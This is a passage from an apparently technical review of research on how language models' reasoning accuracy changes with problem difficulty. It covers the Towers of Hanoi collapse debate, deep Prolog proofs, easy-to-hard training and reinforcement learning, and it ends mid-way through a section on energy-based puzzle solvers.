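| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one gap | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
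| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river | 11 trips for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, or the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

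On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models were at least as accurate as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero. The pattern was the same when both kinds had the same total number of tokens for repeated attempts.

The reasoning models generated more text as the puzzles grew, but less as they neared the point of collapse. They were usually still far below the token limit when this decline began. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on how far such models can use extra computation.

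Later results suggest that failure often comes with a drop in effort, but not always. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five instances of each kind at each level. On at least nine kinds, GPT-5 solved all five instances at the lowest level and none at the highest. On Galaxies, it wrote about 21,000 tokens per instance at the second level and only 5,400 at the highest. On Keen, it wrote more at each successive level, reaching 40,000 tokens at the highest, where it failed all five instances.

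### Did the models run out of space?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the Apple results mostly reflected the design of the tests. It objected that long solutions don't fit within the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. It also pointed out that models sometimes stop on purpose, after writing that the pattern continues and the full list would be too long.

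In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also replied that the collapse comes much earlier. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023. The token limit therefore can't explain the collapse.

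Deliberate stopping is harder to dismiss. *Lost in Context* (2026) sorted failures on puzzles of up to 12 disks into cases where the model gave up because of the length and cases where it lacked the ability. Giving up accounted for 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models that Apple studied most closely, but 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lawsen's objection therefore has some force for the first two models and much less for the others. Even for the first two it is incomplete, because the Apple team's checker usually found an illegal move, which a list that only stopped early would not contain.

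Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns and discussed the moves, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often got stuck in endless loops of legal moves.

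### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, but six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that size. The original study counted every attempt at the unsolvable puzzles as a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from the revised paper. They argued that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already fail with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 trips.

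Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the test with solvable puzzles only. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat makes the puzzle easier because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, keeping every actor with their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 trips, but the solver has nothing to work out after the first two. With a boat for three, this routine is impossible, so the solver has to search for an order that works.

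Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with two-person boats, which Apple used for its puzzles with two and three pairs. The early failure in River Crossing was therefore a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general.

### Long execution and hard reasoning

The Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, has very long solutions in which each next move is easy to find. Lawsen argued that failing to write out hundreds of moves shows little about reasoning, and instead asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself.

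Both arguments seem right, because the two tests measure different abilities. Another of Apple's experiments supports this. The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included an algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi. This suggests that their difficulty was in carrying out the steps rather than discovering them, which is close to what Lawsen claimed. Apple got the same result for Checker Jumping, but that evidence is weaker because a model following the supplied algorithm still has to search, trying possible moves and backtracking when they fail.

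The remaining question is why execution fails. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) had models write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks, so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues had rejected a related explanation, that the collapse comes from randomness in how the model chooses tokens. When they removed that randomness by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, it still collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness left in, it solved 18% of the eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine. But removing the randomness doesn't remove the errors, because a model's most likely next token can be wrong.

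Still, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. If the first mistake with eight disks comes at around move 50, about 2% of moves are wrong. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on it. It also got more than 100 moves right with ten disks, yet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12. Each move apparently becomes less reliable as disks are added, perhaps because there is more to keep track of, or because solutions to puzzles with few disks are common in the training data.

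### Later models on adjustable puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the Apple design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and logic formulas. The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was high on easy instances but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

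Utsho and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a model using a real algorithm would decline gradually, so a sudden fall suggests shallow rules of thumb. This inference is weak because a small, constant error rate can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse, as the earlier Towers of Hanoi example showed. They also define the collapse as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, but even a gradual decline has such a point.

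In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (October 2026), Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested the effect of longer proofs separately from the difficulty of choosing which rule to try, which most puzzles combine. They gave eight models sets of rules and facts and asked whether a statement followed from them. In a typical rule, p is true of X and Y if q is true of Y and X, and s is true of X. To prove p, a model has to prove q and s, each of which may have a rule of its own. The depth is the number of rules in the longest chain. Each relation has only one rule, so the model never has to choose which one to try.

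Half of the statements were provable, so guessing would score 50%. All the models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but most scored close to 50% beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate until depth 16 and scoring 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12 but scored near 50% at depth 22. A conventional Prolog program solves the largest of these problems in half a second.

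As the depth grew, most models increasingly answered that statements were unprovable, even when they were provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. Some correct answers may also have been lucky. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at that depth, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 cases.

Deeper problems were also much longer, growing from about 2,500 tokens at depth 10 to 62,000 at depth 22. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore tested four of the models again on problems that were all about 2,600 tokens long, regardless of depth.

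| Depth | Accuracy, length grows with depth | Accuracy, length fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, where a model only has to find one fact, surrounding that fact with irrelevant text lowered accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points. With the length fixed, accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10. The effects of length and depth are therefore similar in size.

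Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher token limit might improve the scores at the greatest depths. Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. Every rule and fact in those problems is needed for the proof, and copying each one out just once would have used nearly all of that limit.

Scores decline more gently on some tasks. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how the running time of a chain of program stages grows with the size of the input. When the chain grew from one stage to ten, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 68.8% to 35.0% and Kimi K3's from 63.8% to 38.8%. If each stage had independently carried the same risk of error as the first, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 2% on ten stages. The score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 53.8% on one stage to 3.8% on two, almost always because it ran out of time. In *MechReasoner* (2026),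 a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms, GPT-5.5 scored between 20 and 75 percentage points lower on the most complex items than on the simplest, depending on the type of question.

### Sudoku-Extreme in 2026

Language models improved sharply on Sudoku-Extreme, where several leading models of early 2025 had scored zero. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 200 of its puzzles in April 2026, and none solved any. In October they gave newer models 50 puzzles from each of three collections: Sudoku-Extreme, Snowflake Sudoku (an easier variant on hexagons) and Maze-Hard (30×30 mazes whose shortest paths are long).

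| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

GPT-6 Astra was tested on only 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, so its true success rate could be between about 54% and 79%, and the order of the models is uncertain. The rise from zero is far too large to be chance, but better models may not be the only cause. The April models also failed all 200 of their snowflake puzzles, which came from an earlier generator and included some with extra digits filled in. This suggests that something about the April set-up also lowered the scores. The October runs used a high reasoning setting and allowed up to 100,000 tokens per puzzle.

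Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token limit before finishing 14 of the 23 Sudoku puzzles it failed, so a higher limit might raise its score. The maze scores partly measure whether the model can write out a grid correctly. About a third of its maze answers were badly formed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. Most of the other wrong answers were valid routes that were longer than necessary.

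Specialised solvers remain far ahead on these puzzles. Davis and colleagues' own network, which has 800,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 puzzles, solved 99.99% of the Sudoku-Extreme test set. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 51,000 tokens per puzzle, which cost roughly a dollar. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1% on *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles that people wrote for one another and that vary too much for a small specialised network. The collection has no setting for difficulty, so its averages don't show how accuracy changes as puzzles get harder.

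### Deep proofs and broad ones

Written reasoning can also make a model generalise less well. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), a study from Harvard University's Kempner Institute, avoided the problem of unknown training data by training existing language models further on problems of known length. The researchers generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

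For each set of statements, the experiment compared models that learned to write out the proof before answering "true" or "false" with models that learned to answer at once. The sets differed in depth (the number of steps in a proof) and breadth (the number of different statements of a given size). The paper's title compares broad, shallow sets to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

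Models that wrote proofs usually generalised better on the two broad sets, especially the larger ones, but models that answered directly did better on the two narrow sets. The gap reached 50 percentage points on the deepest set, for a seven-billion-parameter model. The pattern held for three model families.

The statements in that deepest set describe pigeons that may each use only certain holes, and the task is to decide whether two pigeons must share one. The proofs can be exponentially long, but a conventional program can find the answer quickly by trying to match each pigeon with its own hole. In the other narrow set, the task is only to check whether a statement appears in a list. A long proof therefore doesn't mean that the answer requires a long calculation, and a model that answers directly may be using a shorter method.

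The models that wrote proofs were less likely to answer "true" for "false" or the reverse. Their results on deep problems suffered because they often never stopped writing and so gave no answer. The Kempner Institute's online summary, also called *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), offers a different explanation, that long traces dilute the information a model needs. That explanation comes from a simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer decides whether one symbol comes before another in a chain. On that task, doubling the network's width doubled the depth that a model answering directly could learn, but raised it by only about 40% for a model that wrote out its steps. Tong and colleagues say that the two settings may involve different mechanisms.

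The study shows that writing out steps does not guarantee that a model can solve longer problems, but its models learned to copy proofs from a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. Today's reasoning models typically learn by reinforcement, which rewards correct answers and lets them develop their own steps, so they could learn to take the shorter route or to stop in time.

### Open problems as evidence

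Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that current systems can go beyond their training data. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the collapse in the Apple study with the gold medals that reasoning models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in a single attempt in May 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer has checked the proof.

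No one had solved these problems before, so the solutions can't have been in the training data. Tests on puzzles with adjustable difficulty can't rule out that possibility. The models of early 2025 got stuck at eight disks, but their successors produced new mathematics. This is strong evidence against the broadest reading of the Apple study, which suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

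But these proofs don't show how accuracy changes with difficulty. There is no scale on which one open problem is twice as hard as another, and the number of years a problem stayed open measures its difficulty for people. Laboratories announce their successes, but we can't compare success rates without a count of the failed attempts.

The scoring also differs, because a mathematician or a program can discard any number of failed proofs and keep the one that works, while the puzzle tests count every failure. A system that succeeded once in a thousand attempts could prove a new theorem, but the same success rate on the Towers of Hanoi would look like a collapse in accuracy.

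## Does training a language model on easy problems improve it on hard ones?

Training a language model on easy problems often improves it on somewhat harder ones, but the improvement shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows. Much of the improvement comes from the model more reliably using abilities it already had. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine familiar steps in new ways, but in controlled tests it has rarely produced a completely different approach.

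The question matters because people can label easy problems cheaply and accurately, while correct answers to hard problems are scarce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) notes that even people with a PhD, or studying for one, get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. If training on easy problems were enough, people could also more easily supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge.

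### How much of the gain easy examples recover

Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard training examples by testing models only on hard questions. Their measure, the Supervision Gap Recovered, is

recovered gain = (E − U) / (H − U)

where U is the model's accuracy without any examples, E its accuracy after easy examples and H its accuracy after hard ones. If these are 50%, 58% and 60%, easy examples provide 8 of the 10 points that hard examples would have added, so the recovered gain is 80%.

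The study sorted questions by six human measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was how poorly smaller language models predicted the answer. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, prompted with eight or ten solved examples. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

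| Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples and test | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Easy examples seem to be nearly as good as hard ones, but only the ARC estimate is precise. The StrategyQA range includes zero recovery. The ratio is unstable when hard examples add little, because its denominator is then small. If they add only two points, a one-point error in E changes the ratio by 50 percentage points.

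A model can also have a high ratio and still fail most of the hard problems. Llama 2 70B scored below 30% on the hard GSM8K problems whether its examples were easy, medium or hard.

Easy examples can still be the better choice for a fixed budget. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and found that spending the budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. On MMLU, easy examples also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

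The advantage weakened when the gap in difficulty was larger. The model recovered 74% of the gain on college questions when given eighth-grade science questions as examples, but only 57% when given third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge a model gained in its original training, and do not conclude that the examples teach new skills. The examples seem to convey more than the answer format, because accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples even when the format stayed the same. But they could not check whether the test questions were in the model's original training data, so some of the apparent generalisation could be memorisation.

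### Difficulty measured by models' answers

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer when they measured difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

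P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher, and a 12% chance when it is two units lower.

The answers came from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on a public leaderboard for each of six datasets. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned (further trained) seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

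Transfer was limited, both from easy questions to hard ones and from hard to easy. It usually weakened as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group of questions improved on groups of similar difficulty, but the benefit shrank quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale onward. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made a model worse at easy questions.

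The pattern also depended on the dataset and the model. Fine-tuning on ARC made almost no difference anywhere. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer across difficulty levels, but the Llama models showed almost none.

### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, transfer weakened as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew. The studies' different conclusions about how much transfer there is could come from differences in the measure of difficulty, the size of the gap, the baseline, or the training method.

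Human and model-based measures of difficulty are often weakly related. The hardest tenth of ARC for language models includes a third-grade question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving, while a postgraduate question about depositing thin films is in the easiest tenth of its dataset. Questions that are hard for people can therefore include many that are easy for models, which would make transfer from easy to hard look better than it is.

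Using ten groups also allows larger gaps in difficulty than a split into easy, medium and hard. But each group's difficulty is relative to the other problems in its dataset. For example, the MATH problems that Kordi and colleagues used all come from the highest of that dataset's five levels, so even their "easy" group consists of problems that people consider hard.

Different baselines may explain more of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy problems with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared it with no further training. Suppose training on hard problems raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, and training on easy ones raises it to 90.9%. Easy training then achieves 90% of the gain from hard training, but improves accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. This could be why easy training appears to work on ARC in the first study but shows almost no transfer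 in the second.

The models also had different amounts left to learn about answering questions. Llama 2 70B was a base model, trained only to continue text, and solved 5% of GSM8K problems without examples but 56% with eight. Such a large rise from so few examples must have come mostly from abilities the model already had. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, so easy examples probably had less unused ability to bring out.

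Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights in five passes through a small set of questions. At first they used the solutions supplied with MATH, but every model became less accurate, so they substituted correct solutions written by models. Some of the losses on distant groups may have a similar cause. Prompt examples don't carry this risk because they leave the weights unchanged. Some of Hase and colleagues' own tests weaken these explanations. The recovered gain stayed high when they used the model-based measure of difficulty, and on three of the four datasets when they fine-tuned a small set of added weights instead of using prompt examples. But those tests kept the same baseline and much the same models, so it is unclear how much each difference between the two studies contributes.

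### A reward model trained on easy mathematics

Researchers can also use easy problems to train a model to judge solutions instead of writing them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained a reward model, which scores proposed solutions, only on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions at every level. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so the ability to check might extend to harder problems than the ability to solve.

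The scores can improve a vote among many attempts. Suppose five attempts answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while three answer 15 and score 0.6 each. A simple majority chooses 12, but a weighted vote adds up the scores and chooses 15, by 1.8 to 1.0. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority, and its advantage was larger on harder problems.

The reward model also helped with programming. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when a reward model trained on introductory problems selected the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, the hardest level, the number solved rose from one to three out of 100.

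Sun, Yu and colleagues also used the reward model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the best result for one set of training data. Reinforcement learning used problems at every level, but human-labelled solutions and known answers came only from levels 1 to 3.

| Model | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
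| After reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. The gain on hard problems was about seven more solved out of roughly 260. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, with their known answers as the reward, had already reached 14.1%. The reward model's ability to choose among solutions is therefore stronger evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation than the trained model's ability to write them.

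### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Most later experiments don't use a learned reward model. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method called GRPO generates a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.26. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, which is a serious obstacle on hard problems.

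Researchers have debated whether this process teaches models anything new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes earlier work in which Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first few attempts, but the original models often caught up when given enough attempts. This suggests that training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

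In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and logic problems at the two lowest levels of difficulty and tested it on harder ones. Accuracy on the harder problems rose by 53 percentage points on Zebra Logic, where clues determine which person has which attributes, but by only 8 points in geometry. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, but at level 5 it stayed at 3% even when training included levels 3 and 4.

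The harder problems in these tests need the same method as the easier ones, so the gains show that the model applies a method more reliably and over a wider range. Sun, Hu and colleagues also tested problems that need a different method. For example, a model might learn to count the words that a few letters can form by working through each case, and then be asked how many five-letter words use only a, b and c, with each letter appearing at most four times. The quick solution is to count all 3⁵ = 243 words and subtract the three that use one letter five times. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most cases. Training also did little to help the model combine two skills it had learned separately.

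*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline with difficulty but more success at combining skills. The model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating shapes. After training on the most basic versions, it solved 70% to 85% of new problems at that level, depending on the type of simulation. It solved 50% to 75% at the next level, 15% to 50% at the one after, and less than 10% at the hardest.

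After training on features such as gravity and a moving box separately, the same model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute this to the structure of programs, since a programmer can often combine skills by joining pieces of code. The model still failed on special cases, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly, which require a different kind of solution.

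### New procedures from familiar steps

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has learned a new procedure. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) therefore uses a task designed so that every step can be checked. A small transformer learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, and then had to reduce a long string to one target letter. The researchers generated all of its training data, so they knew which rules it had seen.

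The experiment made problems harder by making the ordinary solution too long for the model's output limit of 256 tokens. At level 1 the ordinary solution fits, and each further level needs one more step. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 and tested on problems up to level 5. Before this training, it solved none of the 32 test problems at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

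The model did this by finding shortcuts. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step instead of two. Its earlier training data contained no such shortcuts. The reward checked only the output format and the final letter, so a solution with invalid steps could still have earned it, but reinforcement learning increasingly favoured valid steps. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions produced many more invalid steps, because that method also trains the model to copy any invalid steps in those solutions.

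The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels beyond its output limit, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. It also applied one shortcut that was never demonstrated or needed in training, correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. These procedures are new, but the model built them from steps it had already learned. The harder problems also require a shorter way of writing the solution, but not necessarily a deeper idea.

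Reinforcement learning seems to help most when the training problems are just beyond what a model can reliably solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They solved almost no problems with 15 to 20 operations, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already solve occasionally, let them solve more of the problems with 15 to 20. An attempt counted only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, so lucky guesses don't explain the gain.

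On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more accurate but did not increase the number solved within 128 attempts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this explains the debate over whether reinforcement learning extends what models can solve. In their view, standard mathematics and programming tests resemble what models saw in pretraining, so reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more reliable. On less familiar problems, it can help models solve ones they previously could not.

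Generalisation depends on a problem's structure as well as its size. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than in training and problems that needed new arrangements of the operations. Models learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 6) × (5 + 2) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on those nested to the right, such as 8 − (6 ÷ (5 − 2)).

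### Starting when every attempt fails

A model that never solves a hard problem needs some other source of reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues studied this with puzzles in an invented programming language. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before returning to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 training steps the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its accuracy rose suddenly and eventually reached 100%.

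Practice on easier puzzles also worked, but only with the right kind of puzzle. After some basic puzzles, one model practised recognising patterns of colours, while another practised treating colours as binary digits, which was about equally difficult. Only the first model succeeded on the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns. This is good evidence that models can learn procedures they didn't previously use, but it doesn't show that easy training is enough, because both models also trained on the target puzzles. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never solved one, even when given partial credit.

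The best order for easy and hard problems also depends on the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several schedules and tested models on problems harder than those in training.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Even mixture of difficulties | 5.3% | 9.2% | 25.7% |
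| Standard curriculum from easy to hard | 0.7% | 12.6% | 25.6% |
| Best of four gradual schedules | 7.3% | 19.2% | 28.6% |

The best gradual schedule differed from task to task, and some gradual schedules did worse than the even mixture. The last row therefore shows what is possible with the right schedule for each task, not what to expect from any one method. Even with the best schedules, most of the harder problems remained unsolved.

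Another approach is to rewrite hard problems as easier versions that a model can sometimes solve. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that up to 18.9% of previously unsolvable training problems became solvable this way, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model can carry out each step on its own and whether it ever produces a complete solution, both of which researchers can measure beforehand. If the model can do both, training makes it succeed more often. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs to learn those first. Other models know every step but never put them together, and in Qu's experiments with three small language models, some of these did not improve at all. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains.

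However, finding no complete solution doesn't prove that a model can't produce one. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of turning up in 1,024. Some procedures that look new after training may therefore have occurred before it, but very rarely. This possibility is harder to rule out for large pretrained models than for small ones whose training data researchers control.

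## What extends a solver's reach?

A solver can solve harder problems by learning to score candidate answers and searching for a good one, by training on its own solutions to slightly harder problems, or by writing a program instead of an answer. These methods change more of the set-up than the remedies described so far, such as recall, the progressive loss, symbol symmetry, random restarts and a few long training examples. They can extend a solver's reach much further, but they fail in different ways.

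### Searching for a low-energy answer

An energy-based solver learns a function E(x, y) that scores a proposed answer y to a puzzle x. The score, called the energy, should be low if y solves x and higher if it doesn't. To solve a new puzzle, the solver starts with random numbers for y and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

y ← y − λ∇E(x, y)

Here ∇E(x, y) is the gradient, the rate at which the energy changes with each number in y, and λ sets the size of the step. The solver can take more steps on a harder puzzle, as a weight-tied network can.

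*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduced a solver of this kind called IRED. It learns ten energy functions, from smooth to sharp. A smooth function has few valleys where the search could get stuck, but it locates the solution only roughly. The search therefore starts with the smoothest function and uses each result as the starting point for the next function.

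IRED's training adds random noise to a correct solution and trains the network so that its energy gradient matches that noise. Moving downhill in energy then removes the noise. A second loss penalises the network if a corrupted solution has lower energy than the correct one.

Du and colleagues trained IRED on Sudoku grids with 31 to 42 given digits and tested it on grids with 17 to 34. They compared it with an earlier energy-based solver (IREM), a network that passes messages between cells (RRN) and a network with a built-in logic solver (SATNet).

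| Solver | Solved, 31–42 givens | Solved, 17–34 givens |
|---|---|---|
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| RRN | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% |
| SATNet | 98.3% | 3.2% |

The two ranges of givens overlap, so some of the harder grids may have had at least as many givens as the training grids. But all four solvers were tested on the same grids, and IRED did much better than the other three.

These differences were hard to predict from scores on familiar grids. A version of IRED without gradient descent, repeated steps or the second loss still solved 97.0% of familiar grids but only 35.0% of the harder ones. Taking several steps on each energy function instead of one raised accuracy on the harder grids more than any other single change, from 45.1% to 59.7%.

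More steps can't help when the energy is wrong. Du and colleagues found harder puzzles on which an invalid board had lower energy than the true solution, so even a perfect search would have returned the wrong board. Extra steps also barely improved the inversion of matrices that are unusually sensitive to small errors. Going from 10 steps to 40 reduced the error only from 0.211 to 0.206, while the error on familiar matrices was about 0.01.

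### Adding up the energies of small pieces

IRED learns one energy for the whole grid, and nothing ensures that it is right for grids unlike those in training. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (Oarga and Du, 2025) instead learns the energy of a single constraint and adds up copies of it to cover a larger problem.

Graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, shows how this works. Suppose that A is linked to B and B to C, that the colours are red and grey, and that A must be red. An ideal energy for one link would be 0 if its ends differ and 1 if they match. Adding the energies of the two links gives:

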